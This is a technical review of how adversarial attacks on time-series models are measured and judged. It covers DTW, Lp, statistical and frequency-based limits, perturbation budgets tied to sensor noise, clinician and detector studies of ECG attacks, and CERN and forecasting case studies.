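A proof by Belkhouja and colleagues undermines the argument that DTW protects labels. It shows that the set of series within a DTW bound contains every series within the same bound on squared L2 distance, plus others. The larger set gives an attacker more options, but if the L2 set contains a series from another class, so does the DTW set. DTW could still be better in a relative sense if it reduces distances within classes more than distances between them. A map of the distances in one data set of synthetic control charts suggests that it does so there.

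A nearest-neighbour classifier gives a more direct check. It assigns each test series the label of the closest training series, so it is accurate only if close series usually share a label. With DTW, Belkhouja and colleagues measured 38% accuracy on AtrialFibrillation, 56% on Epilepsy, 63% on Heartbeat, 75% on RacketSports and 85% on ERing. On Epilepsy, the closest series had the wrong label 44% of the time, while their convolutional network was 95% accurate. These figures depend on the implementation, including how far the alignment may stretch, and the paper gives no L2 figures for comparison. Even so, they are a poor basis for assuming that a small DTW distance means an unchanged label.

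Later authors have drawn conclusions that this paper doesn't support. The survey *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) relies on the paper in calling DTW more appropriate than Lp norms, and says the attack's changes are harder to notice, but Belkhouja and colleagues didn't test whether people notice them.

### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa propose a different definition. An altered series counts as similar if each of several statistics S₁ to S_m stays close to its original value in every channel:

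|Sᵢ(x_adv) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for every i.

Belkhouja and Doppa use the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how heavy the extremes are). The first two determine the root mean square, since its square is the squared mean plus the variance. The attack adds the differences in these statistics to its loss and minimises the total by gradient descent. They also derive certificates stated in terms of these statistics.

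None of these statistics depends on the order of the values. Moving the peak in (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) leaves them all unchanged, and so does reversing an ECG or shuffling it at random, so a scrambled ECG satisfies the constraint as well as the original does. One of the nine original candidates, autocorrelation, does depend on order, but it isn't in the final set. Belkhouja and Doppa chose among the candidates by how well the optimiser could satisfy them, which is a sensible way to get an attack to converge but has little to do with preserving the label.

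The second idea in the paper is to transform the series instead of adding a perturbation to it:

x_adv = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

The powers apply to each value separately, and every coefficient is an array with one entry per reading. The paper proves that such polynomials reach more adversarial examples than additive perturbations do, but this can't be right in any useful sense for a single series, because x + δ already reaches every possible series if δ is unrestricted. The gain appears when the attacker applies one set of coefficients to many series, since the change then adapts to each input. In a test of such universal attacks on WISDM, polynomials of degree 1 and 2 did better than a constant perturbation, and higher degrees added little. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also transforms the signal,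 using a filter.

The experiments covered nine data sets. On WISDM and HAPT, the attack produced the target class at least 70% of the time in most settings, including against models trained on FGSM or PGD examples. On the chlorine data, it did about as well as FGSM. Against recurrent networks that the attacker had never seen, its success rate ranged from about 5% on pen trajectories of handwritten characters to 89% on CBF, a set of artificial shapes. The paper doesn't establish that the altered series kept their labels.

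### Limits by frequency

A Fourier transform F rewrites a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. To confine a perturbation to certain bands, the attacker transforms it, sets the forbidden frequencies to zero and transforms it back:

δ ← F⁻¹(M · F(δ)), where M is 1 for permitted frequencies and 0 for the rest.

Restricting a perturbation to certain frequencies limits its shape. For example, adding 0.1 to every value changes only the zero-frequency component, while moving a single-point peak by one step changes all the others. The restriction doesn't limit the perturbation's size, so the test also needs an amplitude limit.

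The best justification for limiting a perturbation to certain frequency bands is that equipment removes some frequencies anyway. ECG devices filter out slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, so Chen and colleagues removed those bands from their perturbation while optimising it. *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (2021) imposes the same requirement. Chen and colleagues report 99.64% success after simulated filtering and with the attacker unsure when the recording starts, but they had no equipment for a physical test. Working with frequencies can also make an attack harder to see. According to *Time-Frequency Jointed Imperceptible Adversarial Attack to Brainprint Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2024), ordinary attacks typically leave square waves in an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and people spot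 these more easily than the irregular traces of a frequency-based attack.

A measure can also protect the frequency bands that matter to a doctor, but this works only if the model relies on the same bands. In the 2026 master's thesis *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, Tiwari attacked an ECG classifier and an EEG seizure detector band by band. Perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage to both. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 Hz, which carries the sharp spike of each heartbeat, made the ECG models significantly more robust. The EEG models remained highly sensitive to changes in the slow delta waves, even under strict frequency limits.

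A real system gets this benefit only if something prevents the attacker from changing the signal in the protected band. A filter can't do this between 5 and 20 Hz because it would also remove the heartbeat.

Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, show how far a model's cues can differ from the textbook ones. They split each spectrum into a smooth background, which falls off as frequency rises, and the peaks that stand out from it, such as the brain's alpha rhythm. They then flattened the background, left the phase of every wave alone, and ran already trained models on the result. The scores below are balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 0.5:

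| Task | Model | Original | Background flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, awake or asleep | EEGNet | 0.939 | 0.502 |
| EEG, normal or abnormal | EEGNet | 0.804 | 0.707 |
| EEG, imagined left or right fist | EEGNet | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| ECG, normal or abnormal | ResNet1D | 0.860 | 0.512 |

Taking the signal apart and rebuilding it unchanged did not hurt these models' performance. After flattening, they could still distinguish two stages of deeper sleep, so flattening doesn't simply ruin the signal. Bindra and Panwar conclude that the sleep–wake classifiers depend heavily on the background and not mainly on the rhythms people use to explain these classifiers.

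This result suggests that a rule protecting the alpha band would leave the sleep–wake classifier's main cue open to attack, although the experiment was not itself an adversarial attack, since the changes were large and nobody searched for a harmful one. The ECG result is harder to interpret because the split into background and peaks fitted ECGs poorly, and flattening probably also damages the beat shapes that cardiologists read.

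A perturbation that looks physiological can still change the medical meaning of an ECG. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) built a single perturbation that can be added to any ECG. They kept it below 15 Hz and within 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts, depending on the electrode. It fooled the network it was made on in 82% of cases, a second network in 58% and a third in 31%. Although the attack had no target class, 90.2% of its successes were classified as heart attacks. The perturbation had raised the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the spike, and doctors use that sign to diagnose heart attacks. The patient is still healthy, but a cardiologist who saw only the altered trace might make the same diagnosis as the network.

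Jia and Liao also found that it may matter when the attacker applies the limits. Their attack filtered the gradient at every step, while the baseline computed a perturbation and then filtered it. On the second network the baseline's success fell to 17%, but on the third it did slightly better than their attack, at 35%. The two attacks also used different optimisers, so the timing of the filtering may not explain the whole gap.

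### When timing is the label

A shift in time can matter for heart rhythm, because some arrhythmias (rhythms other than the normal one) differ from the normal rhythm mainly in the spacing of the beats. The case for DTW depends on such shifts being harmless, so it doesn't hold for heart rhythm.

A series of 14 readings can record a heartbeat as 1 at each beat and 0 elsewhere. A regular rhythm has beats at timestamps 3, 6, 9 and 12, and an irregular one has them at 3, 5, 10 and 12. The DTW distance between the two is 0, because DTW can stretch or compress the gaps without adding to the distance. A harmless blip of 0.1 between two beats gives a distance of 0.1, so under DTW the blip is a larger change than the loss of a regular heartbeat. L∞ ranks the two changes correctly here, giving 1 for the change of rhythm and 0.1 for the blip.

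The usual remedy is to let DTW match readings only when they are at most w timestamps apart, so that no beat can move further than that without increasing the DTW distance. With 250 readings a second and w = 10, each beat can move by up to 40 milliseconds. The gap between two beats can still change by up to 80 milliseconds if one comes early and the next comes late. The tester has to decide on medical grounds whether that change is harmless before running the attack.

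Forecasting has a similar problem. If the evening peak in electricity demand arrives an hour late, a good model should change its forecast. So a large change in the forecast after a DTW attack may be a correct response to different data.

### Which measure suits which data

| Measure | Suits | Misleads when |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ or L2 | Series tied to a clock, such as hourly demand; heart rhythm; sensors with a known error per reading | Events can come earlier or later without changing the label |
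| L0 | An attacker who controls only a few timestamps | Small changes to many readings are possible |
| DTW with limited stretching | Gestures and other movements that people make at different speeds | Timing or duration decides the label |
| Summary statistics | Systems with an alarm that monitors those statistics | The order of the values matters |
| Frequency band with an amplitude limit | Signals that pass through a known filter | A real fault or disease produces the same frequencies |

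A tester who isn't sure which measure to use can run the nearest-neighbour check with several of them on the clean data. If one predicts labels much better than the others, it's the best starting point. The tester also has to consider what an attacker can physically do, which the check doesn't measure.

If a paper reports only L∞, its result covers changes to values at fixed timestamps. A spike of height 1 that arrives one step late is outside any L∞ budget below 1, so high accuracy in such a test is no evidence that the model handles late readings. If a paper reports only DTW, readers need to know how far the alignment could stretch and whether timing affects the label. The result is also weak evidence of robustness to L∞ changes. To cover every L∞ change of 0.1 in a window of 500 readings, the DTW budget would have to be 50, which is far more than is needed to flatten a spike of height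 1.

Reporting several measures takes very little work, because anyone who has the original and altered series can compute them all afterwards. *TSFool* (2022) computed DTW distances this way and found an average of 1.17 for PGD's examples and 0.64 for its own. Readers also need the success rates, since an attack can achieve a small average distance by succeeding only on the easy cases.

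## Setting the size of the permitted change

After choosing a measure, the tester has to give the budget ε a number and a unit. Time series values lack the fixed range that pixel values have, so nobody can tell from "ε = 0.1" alone how far an attacker could move a reading.

### Three rules and one electricity load

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues applied the limit of 0.1 used in image papers to z-normalised series, where it equals a tenth of a standard deviation. Su and colleagues, in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, allowed each value to change by up to 10%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many data sets and used on new series without further training. Their printed algorithm limits every change to ε, but they call the budgets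 normalised in their revised abstract, so it is unclear what ε multiplies. One reading is that it multiplies the variance of the input.

Take an electricity load with a mean of 50 kW and a standard deviation of 5 kW, and set ε to 0.1. An attacker may then change a typical reading by the following amounts:

| Rule | Load recorded in kW | Same load recorded in MW |
|---|---|---|
| ε standard deviations | 0.5 kW | 0.5 kW |
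| ε times the reading | about 5 kW | about 5 kW |
| ε times the variance | 2.5 kW | 0.0025 kW |

The first two rules differ by a factor of ten, but neither depends on the unit. The variance rule depends on the unit because variance is in squared units. Switching from kilowatts to megawatts divides each reading by a thousand and the variance by a million, so the permitted change shrinks to a thousandth of its original size. Switching to watts would increase it to 2,500 kW, or fifty times the average load.

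The two rules are the same when the data have a standard deviation of 1, because the variance is then also 1. A tester who wants to reuse a variance budget therefore has to check whether the data were normalised before the attack.

### Ten per cent of what?

A percentage rule makes sense for instruments whose error grows with the reading, but it allows almost no change to readings near zero. A solar panel produces no power at night, so the rule allows no change to its night-time readings, even if the attacker has full control of the meter.

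A percentage limit also depends on where the scale puts zero. Ten percent of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 10% of that is 29 degrees. The problem is worse for air pressure, where an attacker who lowers a normal 1,013 hectopascals by 10% gets 912, which is lower than in almost any hurricane.

Normalisation also changes which readings become zero. Su and colleagues report mean squared errors between 0.41 and 0.69 on unaltered road-traffic data. The raw values are occupancy rates between 0 and 1, so errors that large would make the forecasts useless. They almost certainly measured the errors on rescaled data, and probably applied the 10% limit there too. If so, the attacker can't change readings equal to the mean. In the load example, a reading of 50 kW becomes 0 and can't change, while a reading of 60 kW becomes 2 and can change by 0.2, or 1 kW. Without normalisation,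 the attacker could change these readings by 5 kW and 6 kW.

For bell-shaped data, a change of 10% of the normalised value averages about 0.08 standard deviations, close to the 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use, whereas a change of 10% of the raw load is a full standard deviation.

### When the model rescales the altered window

Many models z-normalise each input window using its own mean and standard deviation, so a perturbation to the window changes both. Suppose a window contains the readings (48, 52, 48, 52), with mean 50 and standard deviation 2. The model normalises these to (−1, 1, −1, 1). If the attacker raises the last reading to 56, the mean becomes 51 and the standard deviation 3.32, and the normalised values become roughly (−0.90, 0.30, −0.90, 1.51).

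The second value has fallen from 1 to 0.30, although the attacker did not change that reading. The last value has risen only to 1.51, whereas a tester who kept the old mean and standard deviation would have expected 3.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues prove in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* that any L∞ budget above zero applied directly to the normalised values includes impossible inputs. Every normalised window has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing one value slightly breaks this, so no recording, altered or not, could produce the result.

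Fink and colleagues measured how much this matters on a classifier that helps CERN operators align the crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. The classifier reads two beam-loss monitors, normalises each channel of each window, and pads short windows at the front with zeros to reach 630 timestamps. It classified 93.9% of 296 unaltered test windows correctly. The table gives its accuracy under PGD, first as the attack program calculated it and then after the researchers ran the altered signals through the real system and discarded any that broke the rules.

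| How the attack handled preprocessing | Accuracy according to the attack | Accuracy in the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalised after every change and left the padding alone | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Kept the original mean and standard deviation | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Could also alter the padding | 71.6% | 91.9% |

Both shortcuts make the classifier look too weak at first. Once the finished examples are checked, it looks too strong, because the attack optimised changes that don't survive preprocessing and missed others that do. The attack therefore has to compute its gradient through the normalisation step.

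The most careless version attacked the normalised and padded input directly, as common attack libraries do by default, and used one budget for everything. It gave an accuracy of 9.5%, compared with 76.7% in the real system.

Four of the six forecasting models that Zhang and colleagues tested use reversible instance normalisation, which normalises the window before the model makes its forecast and then converts the forecast back to the original scale. If an attacker adds 0.5 kW to every reading, the model's normalised input stays the same, but the conversion adds the 0.5 kW to the forecast.

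A budget of "0.1 standard deviations" could refer to the standard deviation of the whole data set or of the window, and the two can differ greatly when the window is flat. Suppose the load idles for a few hours with a standard deviation of only 0.05 kW. A tenth of the data set's standard deviation is 0.5 kW, which is ten times the variation in this window, so after renormalisation the model's input is mostly perturbation. A tenth of the window's own standard deviation is 0.005 kW, which may be less than the meter can record.

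### Longer series

Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can move a linear score Σwₜxₜ by at most

ε · Σ|wₜ|.

If the weights stay the same size as the series gets longer, this limit grows in proportion to its length, as in the earlier example with 500 readings. If the model averages over time, each weight is about 1/T, so the weights sum to about 1 and the score changes by at most about 0.1 at any length.

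Under an L2 budget, the limit is instead ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Making the series four times as long doubles the limit if the model sums over time and halves it if the model averages. A tester who wants to allow the same typical change per reading at every length has to increase the L2 budget in proportion to √T.

Evidence from real models only partly fits this. In 2019, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked a residual network on 85 data sets and found that short series were harder to attack. The data set with the shortest series, each with 24 readings of Italian electricity demand, was the second hardest. In the example they show from it, both FGSM and BIM needed an ε of at least 0.3, three times the default. They attribute the difficulty to short series giving the attacker fewer readings to change.

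That would be convincing for a model that sums over time, but their network averages its 128 internal signals over time before it classifies. A linear model that averaged this way would show no effect of length. The data sets also differ in more than length. Three of the six hardest to attack were simulated, and their classes may be further apart. A cleaner test would be to attack the same series at several lengths, retraining the network for each length.

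Padding can make window length matter even when a model averages over positions. The CERN classifier averages over all 630 positions, including the zeros in front of a short window. If a window has only 315 real readings, the attacker can change only half of what goes into the average. Fink and colleagues don't report accuracy by window length, so the size of the effect is unclear.

In the foundation-model study, Zhang and colleagues directly varied the length of the context, the stretch of past values that the forecaster reads, and let PGD alter half of the readings in it. Lengthening the context from 128 to 512 readings raised the forecast error under attack more than sevenfold, even though longer contexts made the forecasts more accurate on clean data.

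The attacker could alter 64 readings in the short context and 256 in the long one. For a linear forecaster with weights of constant size, altering four times as many readings can shift the forecast four times as far, so the count alone doesn't explain a sevenfold rise. The rise is also surprising because the same study found that the forecast was most sensitive to the most recent readings, and a longer context adds only older ones. Running the attack on 512 readings but letting it alter only 64 would separate the effect of a longer context from that of a larger attack.

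Longer series don't help every attacker. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers* (2026) studies attacks that also try to control which part of a series an explanation program highlights. When the change to each reading was limited, the highlighting spread out as the series got longer, and the attack failed to concentrate it on the short stretch the attacker wanted.

### How small is "minimal"?

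A "minimal" change can mean the smallest change that works or one that the researchers consider small. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use the first sense when they define an adversarial series as the series closest to the original that changes the model's answer. But FGSM and BIM don't search for the closest series, and FGSM uses the full permitted amount of change even when a tenth of it would be enough.

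Forecasting papers also describe their perturbations as small. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* calls its perturbations "minimal yet highly effective". Zhang and colleagues write that "even small perturbations" can steer forecasts. Their main comparison averages results over ε values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and over attacks that alter 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the readings.

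If ε counts standard deviations, the foundation-model budgets are two to eight times as large as the usual image budget of 8/255. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the range, so 8/255 is about an eighth of a standard deviation. For the load in the example, the foundation-model budgets are then between 1.25 and 5 kW. If ε instead multiplies the variance of the raw load in kilowatts, they are between 6.25 and 25 kW, and the upper end is half the average load.

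A change of one standard deviation can be realistic. Here it is 10% of the average load, and an attacker with control of the meter could certainly make it. But it isn't small in the sense used in the image literature. Averaging over budgets also makes it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the largest ones, so readers need the result at each budget.

### Taking the budget from the sensor

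A budget based on sensor noise has a physical meaning. It covers errors that the sensor might produce anyway, and changes by an attacker who wants to hide among them. The CERN study is a useful model because it treats noise within each monitor separately from fluctuations in the beam, which affect both monitors at once. For timestamp t and channel c, the permitted change is

δ_{t,c} = a_c · u_t + b_c · v_{t,c}, with every u and v between −1 and 1.

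The attacker chooses u_t, which is the same for both channels and so moves them together, and v_{t,c}, which can differ between them. Fink and colleagues set a to 0.10 and b to 0.02, multiplied by each channel's standard deviation in the window. They based these numbers on the noise in normal recordings and describe them as a conservative upper bound.

With PGD from a different attack library, the classifier's accuracy was 79.4% under this budget and 66.9% when the attacker could change each channel independently by up to the full 0.12.

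Scaling by the window's standard deviation is questionable, however. A window with a large peak gets a larger budget than a quiet one, although the electronics may be equally noisy in both. In a window that contains only noise, 0.12 standard deviations is about an eighth of the noise's standard deviation, which is too small to be an upper bound on the noise. A fixed budget in the monitor's units would avoid this for the electronic noise. The scaling is easier to defend for the beam fluctuations, which may well grow with the signal.

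For a new system, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Record each sensor while the quantity it measures is steady, and compute the standard deviation s of the readings. If that isn't possible, use the accuracy in the data sheet.
2. Choose a multiple of s. If the noise follows a normal distribution, 3s covers 99.7% of single readings, but one or two readings in a window of 500 will still fall outside. Covering all 500 with 99% probability takes about 4.3s.
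3. Check whether the errors of different channels rise and fall together. If they do, give the shared part its own budget.
4. Add the perturbation in the sensor's units, before any normalisation or padding, and keep the altered readings within the sensor's range.
5. Repeat the test at half and at twice the budget.

Setting each channel's budget from its own noise can change the budgets a lot. Suppose the load model also takes outdoor temperature as an input, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and the noise is 0.1 kW in the meter and 0.05 °C in the thermometer. Three times the noise gives budgets of 0.3 kW and 0.15 °C, or 0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations. A shared ε of 0.1 standard deviations would allow changes of 0.5 kW and 0.5 °C, which are five times the meter's noise and ten times the thermometer's.

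The last step matters because noise estimates are rough and accuracy can fall suddenly as the budget grows. The CERN classifier scored 87.2% at half the chosen budget, 79.4% at the budget itself and 39.2% at twice the budget. If the true noise is twice the estimate, the classifier is wrong most of the time under attack.

Even a well-measured noise budget allows changes that don't look like noise. PGD may shift all 500 readings by 3s at once, in whichever directions do the most harm, which gives the perturbation an L2 norm of about 67s, compared with about 22s for real noise. A second limit on the L2 norm, slightly above 22s, rules out such perturbations. An attacker who controls the sensor and doesn't care about hiding in the noise can go further, and the budget then has to be based on what would trigger an alarm.

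A paper should describe its budget so that a reader can work out the largest allowed change to any reading without opening the code. For the load example, one sentence is enough: "The attacker could change all 96 power readings by up to 0.3 kW each (three times the meter's noise, or 0.06 standard deviations of the training data) before the model normalised the window."

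## Checking that the label still holds and the change escapes notice

With images, testers usually assume that a small perturbation budget ensures both that the true label stays the same and that nobody notices the change. For a time series, either condition can hold without the other. Mains hum on a heart trace is obvious but doesn't change the diagnosis. In a refrigerator log labeled "stayed below 8 °C", raising one reading from 7.9 to 8.1 makes the label false, but nobody would spot the change on a plot.

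If altering the series changes its correct label, the model's new answer may be correct, in which case the attack has not exposed an error. A noticeable alteration that leaves the label intact can still cause an error, but the owner may catch it before it does harm.

### Why both are harder to check

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Time series adversarial attacks* that human judgement is a gold standard for images but mostly not for time series. Anyone can confirm that an altered photograph still shows a horse. In an example from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, a small perturbation to a curve from a spectrograph made a network classify Robusta coffee beans as Arabica, which sell for more. Very few people could identify the bean from either the original or the altered curve.

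It also matters whether the label describes the object or the recording, as in the earlier example of the faulty machine. The beans remain Robusta however the curve is altered, so an expert who examines the altered curve is checking whether it still contains enough evidence to identify them. If it doesn't, no one reading the curve could do better than the model, and the owner has to protect the sensor instead of retraining the model.

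Changes are also easier to see in a curve than in a picture. Chen and colleagues plotted the same two lists of numbers as curves and as greyscale strips, and differences of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 stood out much more in the curves. *TSFool* similarly shows that changing one pixel of a photograph by 37.72% was hard to notice, while changing one reading of an ECG by the same percentage produced an obvious spike.

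Lp norms miss much of what makes a change visible. Raising every reading of a flat line by 0.1 gives a perturbation with the same L∞, L2 and L0 norms as moving the readings alternately up and down by 0.1, but only the second looks jagged. Pialla and colleagues measure roughness by squaring and averaging the second difference, xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁. At each inner reading, the second difference is 0 on the raised line and 0.4 in size on the zigzag. FGSM and BIM often produce such zigzags because they follow the sign of the gradient, which can flip from one reading to the next.

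### What clinicians could tell

The best-known test with doctors is now several years old. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer network that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. PGD left square waves that no heart produces, so they smoothed the perturbation θ before adding it:

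x_adv = x + (1/m) Σᵢ (θ ∗ Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ replaces a value of θ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack uses five such filters, between 5 and 19 readings wide, and averages the results. PGD then adjusts θ with the filters applied, so it searches for perturbations that still work after smoothing. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test ECGs that the network had classified correctly.

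Two clinicians judged the label and the visibility separately:

- *Label.* They looked at 250 pairs, each with an original and its altered version, and decided whether both belonged to the same class. On average they said yes for 246.5 pairs, so only 1.4% seemed to have changed class.
- *Visibility.* They tried to tell the altered trace from the original in 100 pairs for each attack. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%.

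One weakness of the label test is that readers who see two nearly identical traces side by side will tend to say they match, even if they would have diagnosed the altered one differently on its own. Han and colleagues also don't describe any control pairs with different rhythms, which would have shown whether the readers were paying attention to the rhythm.

The two clinicians picked out the altered trace 62% of the time on average, which is better than guessing, although the paper describes the smoothed examples as indistinguishable from real ECGs. The heart-rhythm specialist got 65% right and the other clinician 59%. Both knew that one trace in each pair was altered and had the original for comparison, so a doctor who sees a single trace with no warning would probably catch fewer.

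Chen and colleagues used a better design to test whether the label still held, but with very few recordings. They shuffled 12 original ECGs with 36 altered versions, and three cardiologists diagnosed every trace. Each cardiologist gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original. However, with only 36 altered traces, the true rate of changed diagnoses could be up to about 8%, and the uncertainty is larger because all 36 came from the same 12 recordings.

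The cardiologists thought that instrument noise might have caused the perturbations. They judged rhythm by the spacing of the peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys between them. So a visible change may be enough for an attacker if it looks like an ordinary fault.

In another test by Chen and colleagues, 57 people hired online compared pairs of altered ECGs and chose the one closer to the original. In 81% of comparisons, they chose the ECG from the attack that kept its perturbation smooth over the one from the attack that kept its L2 norm small. This is good evidence that smoothness matches human vision better than the L2 norm does, but it doesn't show whether people would notice either change. The smoothness measure is the variance of the steps between neighbouring values of the perturbation, which is zero for a steady drift of any size. A drift of 0.01 per reading adds about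 5 by the end of a 500-reading window, so the measure needs a separate limit on size.

### Judging the label without an expert

Pialla and colleagues tested a smooth attack on the 128 data sets of the UCR archive, a public collection for time-series classification. It looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−KL(f(x), f(x + r)) + ‖r‖₂ + Σ|rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|.

KL measures how far the model's class probabilities have moved, ‖r‖₂ is the L2 norm, and the last term penalises jumps between neighbouring values. The attack fooled InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier from 2019, about as often as BIM did. In a plotted example, its perturbation had the largest L2 norm of the attacks they compared, yet it was the only one they couldn't see. They judged this themselves and didn't test other readers.

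Instead of an expert, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW) to label the series before and after the attack. On most of the data sets they checked, most labels stayed the same. On three, the classifier put all the altered series into a single class, and they concluded that the true classes had changed.

A fault in the attack or the classifier seems a more likely explanation, because small perturbations that really changed the labels would probably push different series into different classes. The paper also gives the number of data sets as 22 in one place and 23 in another. Even where the labels stayed the same, the check is weak evidence unless the classifier is accurate on clean data, and Belkhouja and colleagues' results with DTW show that it may not be.

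*TSFool* uses distances to the centres of the classes instead. Suppose a series from class i now gets the label j. Let mᵢ be the average of all test series in class i, and dᵢ their average distance from mᵢ. The "camouflage coefficient" of the altered series x* is

C = (‖x* − mᵢ‖ / dᵢ) / (‖x* − mⱼ‖ / dⱼ).

A value of C below 1 means that the altered series is still relatively closer to its original class. For example, if the series is 3 from the centre of its original class and 4 from the centre of the other, and the average distance is 2 in both classes, then C = (3/2)/(4/2) = 0.75.

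The measure works poorly when a class has no typical shape. If half the series in a class peak early and half peak late, their average has two half-height peaks and resembles none of them. C also depends on which series the attacker picks. On ten UCR data sets, *TSFool* averaged 0.81 and PGD 0.99, but *TSFool* attacked only selected series, while PGD attacked every series. When PGD attacked the same selection, it averaged 0.87, so the selection accounts for most of the difference.

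*TSFool* also includes two tests with 65 volunteers, using heartbeats from a two-class data set. In one, volunteers saw each of seven altered heartbeats plotted with each class and chose the class it fitted better. Most chose the original class for five heartbeats and the wrong class for two. That is a poor result for a check on labels, although the volunteers weren't cardiologists. In the other, *TSFool*'s heartbeats got 87% of the votes for fitting the original class better than PGD's did. PGD's perturbations on this data set were about twice as large, which may explain much of that preference. The volunteers weren't asked in either test whether a heartbeat looked tampered with.

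### Programs that look for tampering

Two attacks from 2025 aim to get past a detector, a program that sorts altered from unaltered series.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, first train a detector D on original series and series altered by a many-step version of FGSM. They begin with strong perturbations and weaken them by 20% a round until the detector's accuracy drops to 90% or lower. They then freeze it and attack with steps of the form

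x ← x + ε · sign(∇ₓ[L(f(x), y) − α · log D(x)]).

D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the series is altered, and a larger α puts more weight on hiding.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, observed that a perturbation with a fixed budget is noticeable where the series is flat. In one example, BIM's perturbation made the readings in a flat stretch vary more than five times as much as before. Their attack, TIA, is therefore meant to keep changes within a limit of (σₜ/σ_max) · ε, which is smaller in flatter stretches. Here σₜ is the spread of the readings near time t and σ_max is the largest such spread. TIA also changes only the stretches where the gradient is large.

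The detector is a support vector machine, a simple classifier, that uses two measures of irregularity. Sample entropy is high when similar stretches of the series often diverge at the next reading, as happens when noise is jagged. Detrended fluctuation analysis measures how far the running total of the series deviates from straight lines fitted to short pieces of that total.

The table compares the judges and detectors. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of altered series caught, and runs from 0 to 1.

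| Attack | Judge of the label | Detector | Trained on this attack? | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two clinicians | None | – | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Three cardiologists | None | – | – |
| Pialla and colleagues | Nearest neighbour with DTW | Small convolutional network | Yes | 54.5% accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
| *TSFool* | Class centres; 65 volunteers | Four general anomaly detectors | No | F1 from 0.05 to 0.12 |
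| Sokerin and colleagues | None in the main experiments | Networks of the same type as the classifier | No, only on the plain attack | F1 of about 0.12 |
| Kim, Lee and colleagues | None | Support vector machine | Yes | 61–64% accuracy (guessing: 50%) |

We can't rank the attacks from these results, because the detectors differ so much. Pialla and colleagues' network detected BIM with only 62% accuracy, while the support vector machine reached 78–87% against BIM with the same ε of 0.1. The classifiers under attack and the data sets also differed, but the gap suggests that the network was a weak detector. Its 54.5% accuracy against the smooth attack is therefore poor evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

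The anomaly detectors in *TSFool* were not trained on any of the attacks. They scored an F1 of 0.25 to 0.38 against PGD, but did about equally badly against *TSFool* and C&W, an older image attack that searches for small perturbations. PGD's perturbations were several times larger than those of the other two, so the difference in detection may reflect perturbation size more than camouflage.

Sokerin and colleagues' detectors had an F1 of about 0.76 against the plain attack. Concealing the attack cut this to 0.12, while its damage (1 minus the classifier's own F1) fell only from 0.86 to 0.74. But the same frozen detector was used both to guide the attack and to score it, and the attackers tried many settings and kept the one with the best combined score. The result shows that someone with a copy of the detector can evade it, but it doesn't show whether a new detector trained on the concealed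 examples would catch them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on detectors trained afterwards. When they trained the support vector machine on TIA's own examples, its accuracy averaged only 61–64% over 55 data sets. Accuracy was between 79% and 90% on a data set of starlight curves, depending on the classifier under attack, but close to guessing on many others. They also trained a detector on FGSM, BIM and TIA together and counted an attack as successful only if it both got past the detector and fooled the classifier. Against a fully connected network, TIA succeeded 41% of the time, BIM 7% and FGSM 6%. A more powerful detector might do better, since this one used only two kinds of statistics and the attack is designed to preserve local variation.

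Pialla and colleagues also tried adversarial training, doubling the training set with examples from their smooth attack. The attack's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 data sets, reaching zero on 72. They tested only against this attack, whose fixed penalties discourage large perturbations, so a success rate of zero doesn't rule out harmful perturbations, even smooth ones.

### When nobody looks at the data

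A strong objection to caring about visibility is that many systems process time series without any person looking at them. Han and colleagues point out that consumer devices may record millions of ECGs a week, far too many for clinicians to review. An attacker can then use visible perturbations such as square waves. According to Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), the researchers acknowledged that the attack would be hard to carry out on data from a real device because it requires direct access. An attacker with that access may not need a perturbation at all, since they could replace the whole ECG with another patient's.

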